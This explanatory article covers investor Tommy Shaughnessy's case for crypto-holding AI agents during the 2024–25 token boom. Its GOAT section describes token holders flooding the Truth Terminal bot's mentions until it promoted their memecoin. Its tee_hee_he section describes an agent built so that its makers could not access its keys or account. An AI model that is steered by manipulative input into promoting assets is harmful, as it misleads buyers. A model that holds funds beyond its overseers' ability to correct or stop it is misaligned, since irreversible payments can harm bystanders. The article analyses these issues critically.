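# Tommy Shaughnessy on autonomous onchain AI agents and the 2024–25 agent boom

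## Shaughnessy, onchain agents and the boom of 2024–25

Tom (Tommy) Shaughnessy is an investor and researcher in crypto, the industry built on digital tokens traded on public blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized, and whatever it records and executes is "onchain". In late 2024 and early 2025, Shaughnessy publicly argued that AI agents with crypto wallets were the start of a new economy. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. If that software controls a blockchain account, the agent can pay, trade and collect money. Traders bought large amounts of agent-related tokens. Bankless' *ai16z's Bullish Restructure* includes a market snapshot from near the height of the boom that put the tokens' combined value at $17.5 billion.

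Before moving into crypto, Shaughnessy researched cloud and telecoms stocks at the investment bank Oppenheimer, according to KANDO's profile *Mr Tom Shaughnessy*. He then founded 51percent Crypto Research and merged it into Delphi Digital, a firm that began in 2018 by selling research to crypto funds and institutions. He is a co-founder of Delphi Digital and a founding partner of its investment arm, Delphi Ventures, which has invested its own capital since 2019 and takes no outside investors. He also hosts The Delphi Podcast. He could therefore study a project, invest in it and interview its founder on the podcast, which gave him good access but also a possible interest in the price. A standing notice in Delphi Digital's *The Delphi Podcast* warns that the show carries paid sponsorships and that the host and members of Delphi Ventures may own tokens discussed on it, but doesn't name the tokens.

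In November 2024 Shaughnessy hosted a panel with founders from ai16z and Virtuals, two projects at the centre of the boom, and from the AI companies MyShell and Nous Research. elizaOS's *Crypto x AI Agents* (2024) summarises the discussion. In January 2025 he interviewed the heads of ai16z and Virtuals separately. Much of the surviving record from those months is founders answering his questions, and their answers are not evidence of what he believed.

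### How an agent makes a payment

The elizaOS *Developer Guide* documents an agent framework, which is reusable code that connects a language model to social media, wallets and other tools. In a simple payment example, a user asks an agent on Solana, a blockchain popular with token traders, to send 1 SOL to an address. SOL is Solana's own currency, and an address is the string of characters that identifies an account.

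The framework matches the request to an action, a named piece of code that does one job. It then pastes the recent messages and the wallet's balances into a prompt and asks the model for the amount, the token and the recipient. The model returns a few words of text. Ordinary code then converts 1 SOL into a billion lamports (the smallest unit of the currency), adds a small fee for faster processing, names the paying account and attaches a recent reference value from the chain so that the transaction cannot go through much later.

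The transaction now needs a signature. Every account of this kind has a private key, a secret number used to authorise payments. The operator has stored the key in the framework's settings, and the framework uses it to compute a signature that anyone can check but only a holder of the key could have produced. The signed transaction goes to the Solana network, whose computers verify it, move the money on the ledger and return a confirmation. The agent then reports success to the user. If the model misread the recipient, the payment still goes through, because the signature shows only that the right key authorised it. The guide's security notes therefore tell developers to simulate every transaction and verify the recipient's address before sending.

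Trading works in much the same way. For a swap, the model extracts the two tokens, the amount and how far the price may slip. The framework then gets a quote from Jupiter, a Solana trading service, and signs and sends the transaction. Developers can add fixed rules between these steps. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) includes example code that abandons a swap when a "trust score" for the trade falls below a set minimum.

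A program can open an account like this because opening one is only arithmetic. On Ethereum, another large blockchain, software generates a random private key, derives a public key and an address from it, and has an account, at no cost. There is no application for anyone to approve. The funds stay on the ledger, and anyone with the private key controls them, as the guide *Ethereum accounts* explains. (The guide reserves the word "wallet" for the application through which people use an account. Most writing on agents uses it for the account itself.)

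A US bank must do much more before it opens an account. The federal rule in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires it to obtain a name, an address and an identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The rule keeps a program from being the customer, though a company can meet these requirements and then let software operate its account. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said on 30 August 2024, "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets." He was announcing what he called the first crypto payment between two AI agents, in which one bought language-model output from the other. In the same announcement, which The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction* reported, he urged developers to use Coinbase's wallets.

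### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The boom started with Infinite Backrooms, an experiment that had little to do with payments. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, launched it in March 2024 and had two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, talk to each other about the nature of existence. Their conversations produced, among other things, a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene internet picture from the 1990s. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, Ayrey launched a second bot, Truth Terminal, on 17 June, with its own account on X. Lazar (2024) says in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* that Ayrey made it by further training Llama 70b, a model whose weights anyone can download, on his conversations with Claude Opus.

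Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), came across the account. After a public exchange on 8 and 9 July 2024, he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) calls the recipient an autonomous chatbot. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin — it endorsed GOAT* objects that the money went to Ayrey, who ran the bot and could shut it down.

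Three months later, on 10 October, an unidentified person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token on Solana. GOAT was a memecoin, a token that people trade because of a joke or the attention it gets, and that carries no claim on earnings. Neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal created it, although a popular version of events had the AI launching its own coin. An X user asked the bot for a Solana address to send it some GOAT, and the bot posted one. Its endorsements of the coin brought in buyers.

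The market capitalisation of GOAT (the price of one token multiplied by the number in circulation) passed $225 million within about a week and came close to $900 million before the end of October. McGrath (2024), in *Ew*, puts the peak at $1.3 billion in November and the value on 19 December at $510 million. These figures do not measure money that anyone raised or that the bot earned, and the tokens' owners could never all sell at the latest trading price.

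On 20 October, Truth Terminal's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million at 52 cents each, and so the bot became known as the first AI millionaire. Blockworks put the combined holdings of Ayrey and the bot at about 0.3% of all GOAT, which meant that nearly all the paper gains belonged to other people.

A buyer of GOAT got no share in Truth Terminal, no vote over it and no income from it. The price reflected how far traders expected the joke to spread. Lazar calls memecoins a way of monetising and quantifying "memetic fitness", an idea's capacity to spread, which was one of the bot's main subjects. Others soon launched similar tokens. Fartcoin, which another unidentified person launched in October based on a chatbot's idea, was worth more than $1 billion by mid-December.

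### Virtuals and Luna

Virtuals Protocol offered tokens with a closer connection to a working agent. These are usually called agent tokens, meaning that their promoters tie the price to a particular agent, agent framework or agent platform. Shaughnessy and Pondering Durian (2025) noted when introducing the company's chief executive in *Jansen Teng* that Virtuals had evolved from a gaming DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that holds money onchain and makes decisions through its token holders. By November 2024 Virtuals was calling itself a "co-ownership layer" for AI agents in gaming and entertainment, a description preserved in Cypherhunter's *Virtuals Protocol*. In practice it was a launchpad, a service for creating an agent and selling a token linked to it.

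Each new agent came with one billion tokens, which Four Pillars explains traded against VIRTUAL, the platform's own token. Buyers had to pay in VIRTUAL, directly or through an intermediary, so interest in any agent also created demand for VIRTUAL.

What Virtuals said it was selling sounds much like a share in a company. In a description that QuickNode carries, Virtuals promises buyers a stake in the agent's activity, governance rights and "revenue potential". An agent's income would collect in an onchain treasury and periodically go towards buying that agent's tokens on the market and destroying them, a procedure known as buyback and burn. Holders would receive no payment and would gain only if the smaller supply pushed up the price.

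Virtuals had money for such purchases, but much of it came from speculation in the tokens themselves. In *Spotlight*, Alea Research counted nearly 13 million VIRTUAL in trading fees since October 2024, which the Virtuals team planned to spend on agents' tokens over 30 days. At VIRTUAL's highest price, those fees would be worth about $65 million.

The platform's best-known agent was Luna, an animated character that began as a virtual K-pop idol and became known for live streaming. Virtuals said its agents could collect viewers' gifts on TikTok and use onchain wallets. The title of a mid-January interview, When Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025), gave Luna's value as $17 million.

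VIRTUAL itself was far larger. Its market capitalisation briefly passed $5 billion on 2 January 2025, at a price just above $5, according to BeInCrypto's *VIRTUAL Exceeds $5 Billion Market Cap but Faces 15% Pullback*. That figure is correct only if all one billion VIRTUAL tokens were in circulation. CoinGecko's *Virtuals Protocol*, at a later date, counts about 660 million as tradable, which would make the market capitalisation about $3.3 billion at the same price. The $5 billion figure is therefore safer to treat as an upper estimate.

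### ai16z and Eliza

The name ai16z is a joke on Andreessen's firm. Its founder, the programmer Shaw Walters, set it up as an investment DAO, a pool of crypto money that an AI agent would invest with advice from token holders. The token launched on 26 October 2024, according to Grapefruit, a writer for the crypto outlet ChainCatcher. A mention by Andreessen that month took its market capitalisation to nearly $100 million. According to Digital Money Box's *AI-Powered VC Fund ai16z Is Reaching $2 Billion Market Cap*, the weight of each holder's vote was supposed to depend on how many tokens they held and how good their earlier suggestions had been.

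Developers also had reason to pay attention because Walters and his collaborators had released Eliza, later ElizaOS, an open-source agent framework dating from July 2024. To make an agent with it, a developer writes a "character file" that sets out the agent's personality, backstory and language model, then connects the agent to services such as X or Discord and adds plugins for the blockchains it should use. Some components give the model current information, such as market prices and wallet balances, while others carry out actions or save facts from conversations to long-term memory.

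Eliza's strength was in these connections, not in greater intelligence. Gao and colleagues ran three Eliza agents on GAIA, a benchmark of practical problems for AI assistants, and decided each answer by majority vote. The agents scored 19.4%, compared with 29% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Many people still built with Eliza. The framework had more than 80 contributors by the time of Shaughnessy's November panel, and more than 7,700 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it by around the new year. Interest in agents extended well beyond Eliza. Agents dominated a large Ethereum community hackathon of about 713 projects that November, and Blockworks' *The AI agent invasion* gives much of the credit to a Coinbase toolkit that made agents easy to build.

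Gao and colleagues report that projects with agents built on ElizaOS had a combined market capitalisation above $20 billion on 1 January 2025. This is more than Bankless' total for the entire agent sector at about the same time, so the $20 billion must include established crypto projects that had added an Eliza agent but whose value came mostly from something else.

Anyone could use Eliza's code for free, so its popularity did not by itself benefit holders of the ai16z token. On 30 December, Le (2024) wrote in *Ai16z Revamps Tokenomics to Lead Decentralized AI Market* that the framework had spread widely but the token still lacked a mechanism for sustaining its value. The team proposed to fix this with its own launchpad, modelled on pump.fun, in the first quarter of 2025.

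Buyers did not wait for it, and on 28 December the token's market capitalisation jumped from $1.01 billion to $1.5 billion, according to The Defiant's *Ai16z Surpasses $1 Billion Market Cap as it Considers Memecoin Launchpad*. By the 31st it was close to $2 billion. It peaked in the first days of January, at $2.58 billion according to Pandey's *AI16Z Token Hits $2.5B Market Cap, Surpassing BONK and Pudgy Penguins*, $2.7 billion (at a record price of $2.47) according to Unchained's *AI Meme Tokens Like Fartcoin Dominate Crypto Markets Suggesting Powerful 2025 Trend*, and $2.8 billion according to Bankless. These figures differ about as much as one would expect if the outlets checked a fast-moving price at different hours.

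Shaughnessy (2025) used the rounder figure of $2.5 billion in the title of *Shaw*, his interview with Walters, which Delphi released on 5 January. His interview with Jansen Teng of Virtuals followed on 10 January, with the phrase "Race to Billion-Dollar Crypto-AI Agents" in its title.

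## His case for joining AI agents to crypto

Shaughnessy was arguing for combining AI and crypto before any of these tokens existed. In a thread in May 2024, the month before Truth Terminal's X account opened, he compared a company keeping its AI as a "centralized black box" with people around the world owning and governing AI and getting paid for their part in it. This argument is about who should own AI and doesn't depend on agents holding wallets.

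Projects would use crypto to record ownership and pay people. A project could issue tokens to anyone who supplied computing power, data or code, in any country, and let token holders vote on what to do next. Pondering Durian, a pseudonymous analyst at Shaughnessy's firm, developed the idea in Delphi Digital's *DeAI IV*, an October 2024 report on "The Agentic Economy". Pondering Durian argues that a project could more effectively pay the people who supplied a model's data and training, because a public ledger can record those contributions.

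Governance is a weak point in the plan. If votes depend on tokens, whoever buys the most tokens has the most say, and Pondering Durian writes that DAOs "have generally been a disaster". The report's suggested remedy is futarchy, in which traders bet on whether a proposal would raise the price of the group's token, and the group adopts the proposal if they expect it to. MetaDAO, a project on Solana, already worked this way, but Pondering Durian describes such systems as little more than experiments. Futarchy also serves whatever goal the group chooses to measure, and a rising token price is good for investors but may have little to do with what users of an AI model need.

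Money is a bigger problem. Delphi Digital's *DeAI Compressed*, a short version of the firm's thesis, concedes that Big Tech has a "pronounced advantage" because models improve with more data and computing power. According to the October report, Fetch.ai, part of the largest crypto project that aimed to build general AI, spent $100 million on AI chips, while the biggest cloud companies were investing about $200 billion a year. A community that wanted to own a leading model would have to close a gap of about 2,000 to one or find a way to train good models with much less money.

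### The thread of 31 October 2024

Shaughnessy published his thread on agents three weeks after GOAT launched. Pondering Durian's report was already out, and much of the thread summarises it, including the claims about apps, games and prediction markets.

Shaughnessy, a partner at Delphi Ventures, wrote that AI makes apps far cheaper to build, while crypto supplies capital and incentives. In a comment under one of the firm's reports, he called "English is the hottest new programming language" a "banger line". PonderingDurian credited the line to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It sums up Shaughnessy's point about AI well, since people who can describe a program in ordinary language can increasingly get a model to write it.

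Even if code becomes cheap, an app's founder still needs users and a reason for people to help. A token can provide both, because early supporters gain if the app succeeds. MyShell, a company on Shaughnessy's November panel, ran an AI app store on this principle. Users could stake money on an app, earn points if it became popular and later exchange the points for a share of the app's earnings.

The two halves of the claim conflict, though, because the cheaper an app is to build, the less outside capital its developer needs. Tokens also attract people who have no interest in the app, which makes its early popularity hard to interpret. Pondering Durian admits that most AI applications "do not explicitly need crypto", and Shaughnessy's own firm soon provided an example. In December 2024 he presented DelphAI, a tool the firm used to assess pitches from companies seeking investment. That is useful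 work for a language model, but it doesn't require a token or a wallet.

Shaughnessy also expected agents to run the economies inside games. Games are a sensible place to start, since many already have currencies, goods and traders, and a mistake there does less harm than a mistake with someone's savings. The Delphi Digital report describes some early attempts. In AI Arena, players trained an AI to copy their fighting style and then sent it to fight other players' AIs. Virtuals filled a world on Roblox, a popular games platform, with unscripted agents.

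Neither game needed a blockchain for the part that involved AI. Pondering Durian says the same of most of the examples and adds that many gamers see crypto as an unwelcome distraction. The case for crypto is that players who want to leave a game after spending years and a lot of money on characters and items would like to own them independently of the company that runs it, and that agents from different games could trade if they had a common currency. This would require game companies to accept goods they did not sell, which they have little reason to do while they make money from selling their own.

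The claim about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, is stronger. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders put the chance of the event at roughly 30%. Big events draw plenty of trading. Polymarket, the main crypto venue, had $1.8 billion in volume on the 2024 US presidential election. But few people will research how many passengers will use Singapore's trains next year, even if the government would find the forecast useful. An AI agent can do the research cheaply, place the first trades and give others a price to react to. Agents could also write the questions and help settle disputes about the outcome. GenLayer, one of the projects in the report, planned to have several language models reach a joint decision on such matters.

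Crypto has a clear role here because it lets traders in many countries, including agents, bet in one market and receive their winnings immediately. But cheap research doesn't guarantee that anyone will take the other side of a trade. If every agent in an obscure market is well informed, none can expect to profit from the others, so somebody who wants the forecast must pay them to take part. A government might do that, but it could also ask several models for forecasts and average them.

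### What "CANT happen at Web2 AI labs"

Shaughnessy added the examples of recent agents himself. He pointed to the sequence from Truth Terminal to Luna to tee_hee_he, a bot whose developers had locked its account credentials inside secure hardware, and wrote that this "CANT happen at Web2 AI labs". Web2 is crypto slang for the internet of company-run platforms.

This is hard to defend as a technical claim, because large AI companies made Truth Terminal's main ingredients, Llama and Claude.

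It is much better as a statement about permission. Ayrey, the stranger who created GOAT and the traders who bought it all acted without asking for approval. A large company is responsible for what its products post and what it sells, so it is hard to imagine one allowing these events. Crypto let people combine each other's work quickly, and agents with odd personalities and their own money appeared within weeks.

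How much that freedom is worth depends on what people learn from the experiments. The sequence showed that an agent could attract attention and that traders would put a price on that attention. It gave little evidence that people wanted to pay agents for work, since GOAT's buyers were not paying for work.

### Payments, the most practical argument

Pondering Durian's case for crypto rests mostly on the expectation that agents will need to pay for things. Identity checks and slow settlement, which can take days, are obstacles to using banks. A person can authorise an agent to use a bank account, but this becomes awkward if one job passes through hundreds of small agents in different countries, each charging a tiny amount. Opening a payment company account for every agent and paying a fee of about 3% would, in the Delphi Digital report's terms, put an unnecessary tax on innovation.

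An agent with a crypto wallet could pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. More than $172 billion worth were already in circulation, and people and companies were moving them at a rate of over $7.5 trillion a year. This is good evidence that the payment system works at scale, but much weaker evidence that agent tokens such as VIRTUAL, ai16z or GOAT are worth holding. An agent can pay in stablecoins without using any of them, so the payments argument could be right even if most agent tokens become worthless.

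It is also unclear that conventional companies would fail to adapt. Payman, one of the start-ups in the report, let agents pay from regular bank accounts as well as in crypto. Pondering Durian calls crypto's role "far from certain" and considers companies such as Apple and Google better placed in many ways because they already have the customers and their data. The report describes existing companies and institutions absorbing AI as the likely course. Its author is betting that crypto has a better chance than market prices imply, without predicting that it will win.

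### His reservations

Shaughnessy tempered the optimism in his thread by predicting that 99% of AI influencers, the agents that exist mainly to build an audience, would die. Audience size was the main attraction in this market, but anyone could create another character with a free framework, and the number of agents grew much faster than the number of people willing to follow them. If an investor put the same amount into the tokens of 100 such agents and 99 fell to zero, the survivor would have to rise a hundredfold just to return the original money.

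He also thought agents needed better models, networking and payments. Pondering Durian's report explains why shortcomings in each area were serious obstacles. Language models produced false information and misinterpreted vague instructions, which is dangerous when the output moves money. The Eliza agents' low score on the GAIA benchmark shows that agents still needed much improvement.

Networking means getting many agents to work together by finding one that can do a task, passing it the right information and combining the results. Researchers had made progress in the laboratory. GPTSwarm, for example, treats a group of agents as a network diagram in which the points are model calls and tools, and the lines show how information flows between them. Software adjusts the prompts and the connections to improve the group's performance. But such systems normally rely on one central scheduler. Pondering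 Durian passes on a complaint that developers who wanted to spread the work across independently owned computers lacked "entire categories of infrastructure".

Payments are on this list even though they were supposed to be crypto's great strength. Sending the money was easy, but developers still had to decide how an unreliable program should hold a private key, how much it could spend and who could stop it. Pondering Durian calls key management by autonomous agents "complex and fraught with risk".

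Finally, Shaughnessy described economies run by agents as "quite a ways out". This was more cautious than the report he was summarising, whose author expected the shift to be "faster than most imagine". He gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong, but like a good part of the thread, it weighed against buying GOAT. If an economy of agents was still far off, the hundreds of millions of dollars at which traders valued the token that week could not reflect anything agents would earn soon.

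### One model or many

Shaughnessy returned to ownership in an interview recorded at ETH Denver, an Ethereum conference, and released on 27 February 2025. He said he didn't want to live in a world where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, "controls a single model that dictates our lives", according to Bankless' *AI ROLLUP #13* (2025). If people come to rely on one model for advice, work and decisions, its owner can change its answers or cut them off, and they have no other model to use.

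That objection is to a monopoly, and crypto is only one possible defence against one. Others are competition between companies and models that anyone can download and run. Shaughnessy noticed this himself in *José Macedo and Pondering Durian*, a mid-2025 episode of The Delphi Podcast, when he said, "We're getting freedom from China and centralization from the US." Chinese companies were giving away the best open models without using crypto tokens.

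His partner José Macedo doubted that companies would keep publishing their models. In the same conversation, he argued that they publish when they are behind, because it hurts the leaders and attracts developers, and that they would stop if they got ahead. If he is right, there is room for a community that pays people to build an open model and has no lead to protect. It would still need to find the money, and its token holders might want to charge for a successful model, just as shareholders would.

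Another argument in the Bankless conversation was that Silicon Valley would probably keep the largest, most general uses of AI, while crypto would get the "long tail", a huge number of specialised agents that each serve a small market. One example was Billy Bets, an agent that placed sports bets. A token could help a project too small or too strange for a venture capital firm raise money from a few hundred enthusiasts.

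In the mid-2025 episode, Shaughnessy gave his own reason for believing in the long tail. He found it "really difficult to imagine" the big AI companies capturing every field, because in each one they would face people who worked on nothing else. But he was talking about AI start-ups in general, and most start-ups sell shares and never issue a token. He also admitted that he went "back and forth", wondering what room was left when Google kept releasing dozens of AI products at once. He expected the big companies to buy the successful start-ups, so that Delphi might "end up with Google and OpenAI stock anyway". That would be a good result for an investor, but largely the same companies would still control AI.

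Shaughnessy looked for investments with a proprietary model, unusual data or a useful integration with a business, because competitors could not easily copy these. This is a sensible test, and most agent tokens would have failed it, since their creators used other people's models and free code. But it is somewhat at odds with his dislike of black boxes, because a proprietary model is closed to outsiders whether a company or a group of token holders owns it. His firm's other interests were closer to the May 2024 argument, especially networks for distributed training, in which many separately owned computers train one model together.

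### Delphi's stake

Shaughnessy had a financial interest in the success of projects combining crypto and AI. He said in the mid-2025 episode that Delphi had invested more than $25 million in such projects over the previous three years. The headline sponsor of the October report was Olas, a project that offered people a share in "autonomous agent economies". The report lists Olas among the projects laying the foundations for a market in agents' services.

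None of this makes the argument wrong. Delphi began investing in the area well before agents became fashionable, and people often invest in technologies they believe will matter. His reservations deserve some extra weight, because an investor who only wanted to push prices up would be unlikely to announce that 99% of the most popular kind of agent would die.

Delphi stood to gain if others shared its enthusiasm, which matters most where readers had to rely on Shaughnessy's judgement. Anyone can check that a program can hold a private key and send a payment. In October 2024 it was much harder to judge how many people would want to hire agents, or which of hundreds of projects were worth attention.

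## How autonomous the agents were, and what that meant for safety

Much of the excitement about these agents came from calling them "autonomous", but people used the word for agents under very different amounts of human control. Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024) describes Virtuals' agents as able to act autonomously and control live wallets. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* calls Truth Terminal's X profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but later mentions the operators behind it.

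Four questions help in assessing each agent: who chose its actions, who held its private key, who could edit or stop it, and who could check any of this from outside. The answers can differ for the same agent, as when a model chooses every trade but the agent's developer keeps a copy of the key and could empty the wallet at any time.

| Agent | Who chose the action | Who held the private key | Who could edit or stop it | Who could check |
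|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | The model wrote posts and Andy Ayrey approved them | Ayrey had access | Ayrey | Outsiders had to trust Ayrey |
| Luna | The agent, according to Virtuals | Unclear | Whoever ran the software | Outsiders could see payments, but not who decided on them |
| ai16z's investing agent | In the plan, a model using token holders' advice | Unclear, though Eliza's usual setup gives the operator a copy | Whoever ran the software | Outsiders could see payments, but not who decided on them |
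| tee_hee_he | A model, on a schedule its makers set | A program inside sealed hardware | Its makers could switch it off, and could recover its accounts after seven days | Anyone able to compare the code with the hardware's certificate |

### Why Truth Terminal promoted GOAT

According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024), Ayrey said in July 2024 that he approved Truth Terminal's posts before publication but that the thinking behind them was solely the bot's. Blockworks also described him as approving the posts in October, when GOAT launched. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, in which tee_hee_he's makers describe their own bot, uses Truth Terminal as its example of an agent that shares its X account and private key with its creator.

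Someone who can reject an account's drafts has less control than someone who writes them, but can still steer the account. Blockworks' writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were trying to get its attention. No outsider could have confirmed or ruled this out.

The bot supplied the idea for GOAT. On 10 October it announced that it would keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until it existed. Somebody else then made the token for less than $2, and several X users replied to the bot with the token's address.

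Accounts differ on how the bot began promoting GOAT. CoinDesk reports that the coin's holders tagged the bot constantly until it responded and began to promote the coin, and Squiffs writes that traders "coaxed" it. The Information says that the bot hyped GOAT immediately and without any prompting by Ayrey. This rules out a push from Ayrey but not from the traders, because a language model that reads its mentions is prompted by strangers' messages as much as by its operator's.

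Ayrey's diagnosis supports the version with the traders. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," he wrote, meaning that anything the model was likely to write next would promote a coin. He added that he would need to rethink how the bot handled mentions, so he could evidently change what it read and therefore much of what it wrote.

The bot still did not promote every token that people pushed on it. Other groups sent its wallet hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own memecoins in the hope of an endorsement, but by mid-October it had promoted only GOAT. Ayrey also owned some GOAT. He said he deliberately kept his holdings low so that greed would not drive his decisions. That was sensible, but he still had a financial interest in the token whose advertisements he was approving.

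### Luna, ai16z and the two founders

Virtuals claimed that its agents controlled wallets in the sense that their output could trigger a signature, even if a company also had the key. The blockchain doesn't show whether a model or a person decided to pay, because the signature looks the same either way.

Shaughnessy and his colleague Pondering Durian interviewed Jansen Teng, the head of Virtuals, in January 2025. Their episode notes list a discussion of "autonomous capabilities" and a segment called "Agent Autonomy Vision". Teng described his hopes more fully in Analyse Asia's *Virtuals Protocol and the intersection of Agentic AI & Web3*, where he said he would be proud to demonstrate the economic value of a society in which agents influence humans and each other, and humans influence agents.

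That vision of agents as participants in an economy is compatible with a good deal of human control. Virtuals later moved into robotics, with a laboratory of 30 humanoid robots. Koetsier's *AI, agents, robots* introduces a conversation with Teng that covers why teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, is "the bridge to full autonomy". If the company still needs teleoperation, its robots are not yet fully autonomous.

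Shaw Walters, the founder of ai16z, was blunter about what agents could do. Shaughnessy and Ejazz, of the investment firm 26 Crypto Capital, had interviewed him a few days earlier and asked whether agents such as ai16z's would start trading with their own funds. Walters answered that language models were unsuited to direct trading. He thought that feeding a model a series of prices and letting it decide what to buy would certainly produce trades, but not necessarily profits. ChainCatcher's *Top Dialogue* (2025) carries the conversation in a translation that went through Chinese, so his exact wording is uncertain.

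He thought the models were better at turning messy text into usable data. His team was testing this with a system that read tips in group chats, treated each as a real trade and tracked how it would have turned out. A few people were very good at picking tokens, and the system could then give their advice more weight. He was also keen on software that manages liquidity pools, which are pots of tokens that other people trade against for a fee. Both systems would rely heavily on measurement and ordinary code, so the model would have less to decide than the phrase "AI investor" suggests.

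Walters compared the state of agents to "dogs playing poker". People are amazed at first to find four dogs at a card table, but within a few weeks they want to know whether the dogs play well and make any money. The comparison was candid, given that his own project's token had just peaked. He still expected agents to do nearly all token trading eventually.

The operator of an Eliza agent supplies its private key, and so can also spend its money. One of the hosts pointed out that people had to trust an agent's developer for information about its model, design and hosting. Walters agreed that this was a gap and expected someone to build a public register of agents. He recommended trusted execution environments to guard against someone taking the keys and stealing the money.

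### How tee_hee_he kept its key from its makers

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed area of a processor that can prove which code it runs and hide keys from the machine's operator. People from Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the crypto research group Flashbots, used one to build the agent tee_hee_he, which went live on 29 October 2024.

Normally, whoever runs a computer can read its memory, including any key a program has stored there. tee_hee_he ran on Intel's TDX, which seals off an entire virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The operator can turn this machine on or off but can't look inside it or alter it while it runs, and the makers gave it no administrator login. The program generated its Ethereum private key and signed payments inside the sealed machine, so only signatures came out.

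Outsiders also need to know that the machine runs the program its makers say it does. The hardware produces a certificate containing a hash of the machine's software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Intel's signature shows that the certificate came from genuine hardware. A sceptic can read the published code, build it, and compare its hash with the one in the certificate. If the hashes match and the code contains no instruction to release the key, the makers never saw the key.

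The X account was harder because its makers already knew the password. They set up an email account with no recovery options and gave its login to the program, which replaced the password with one it generated. The program then opened X in an automated browser, changed the X account's password, linked the new email address, removed any phone number or connected app and logged out every other session. After these steps, it requested a certificate containing the account's username as evidence that the takeover was complete. It then posted every 30 minutes.

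This is a real improvement on asking people to trust Ayrey, but it leaves important things unproved, several of which Nous Research acknowledges. The language model ran outside the sealed machine, and the makers trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models, to return the model's answers unaltered. Anyone able to tamper with those answers could have chosen the bot's words without changing the certificate. After seven days, the program printed the account credentials to a log that its administrator could read. The makers could also cut the power at any time.

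The check was hard for the public to carry out. The makers' post links to the source code but has the word "TODO" where links to the packaged software should be. The check also depends on the processor being secure, and Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* acknowledges a need for "far superior solutions" to the TEEs now on sale.

Shaughnessy's October thread ended its list of agents with tee_hee_he, which he presented as something that could not happen at a conventional AI company. The bot's makers instead credited its independence to the hardware, and wrote that agents could run just as easily on X, TikTok or Stripe if those companies moved part of their login systems into TEEs. Crypto's advantage was that a private key is much easier to hand over than a password. Most blockchains could not have kept such a secret, because everything on them is public.

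Traders were less interested in these distinctions. Thirty-four minutes after the makers introduced the bot, a stranger created a memecoin called TEE, according to Phala, a company that supplies TEE software. The makers had no connection with the coin.

### Correcting agents in public

Locking developers out of an agent stops them from stealing its money, but it also stops them from fixing mistakes. The seven-day limit for tee_hee_he was a compromise. An agent with no such limit would keep following a bad instruction for as long as someone ran the machine.

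The approach to safety that came out of the roundtable Shaughnessy hosted on 22 November 2024 relied on the ability to fix mistakes. According to Delphi Digital's episode notes, the discussion spent about 11 minutes on "Testing in Production vs Safety" and another 25 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. The elizaOS summary calls the participants' approach "bottom-up alignment", in which developers release agents into real social settings, in public view, and use people's reactions to correct them. The summary presents this open experimentation as the most effective way to align agents with human values.

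This argument has some merit. A developer testing a bot in private would probably not have thought to expose it to thousands of traders who each wanted it to praise a coin. Because Truth Terminal was already posting in public, the weakness appeared within days of GOAT's launch, and outsiders could study it. Karan, a co-founder of Nous Research who had also helped build tee_hee_he, wanted a wider range of people to join in and asked for help from people who had studied philosophy or religion.

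Walters went further and said that the amount of bad things happening was "directly proportional to how much we're aligning these agents toward good". He presumably meant that mishaps teach developers what to fix. But an agent can do a lot of damage without anyone improving it.

The approach is weakest when agents handle money. If a chatbot says something offensive, its developer can delete the post and apologise, but a confirmed payment on a public blockchain is final unless the recipient chooses to send it back. Correcting the agent afterwards helps later users but not those who have already lost money, many of whom will be bystanders who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

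Public reactions are also a poor guide for an agent if the people reacting have something to sell. GOAT's holders gave Truth Terminal constant feedback that encouraged it to promote GOAT.

The elizaOS summary records no reply from the panel to the problem of irreversible payments. The best available reply is to limit the money lost in learning from mistakes. A developer can give an agent a small balance, cap each payment, restrict the addresses it may pay and require a person to approve anything larger. These measures would work well against a misread address, but they would do little about an agent whose words influence what other people do with their money, as Truth Terminal's did. Each measure also makes the agent less autonomous.

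Shaughnessy's position in this argument is not on record. The summary attributes no view on safety to him.

### The McCormick interview

His views on AI risk in general are clearer from The Delphi Podcast's episode *Mike McCormick*, released on 9 October 2025. McCormick founded Halcyon, a non-profit with an attached investment fund that helps people start projects in AI safety and security. His concerns included AI-assisted biological weapons, mass surveillance and the loss of human control over a superintelligent system. He favoured continuing to develop AI with protection at many levels, from leaving data about viruses out of a model's training to stockpiling masks.

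One of his investments, the AI Underwriting Company, helps businesses sell their agents together with insurance against the agents' mistakes. McCormick expects insurers to demand safer products, as he says they once did with seat belts in cars. An insurer could insist on spending limits for an agent with a wallet and compensate anyone the agent harmed. But an identifiable operator would have to buy the policy, which would be difficult in a market where people launch tokens anonymously.

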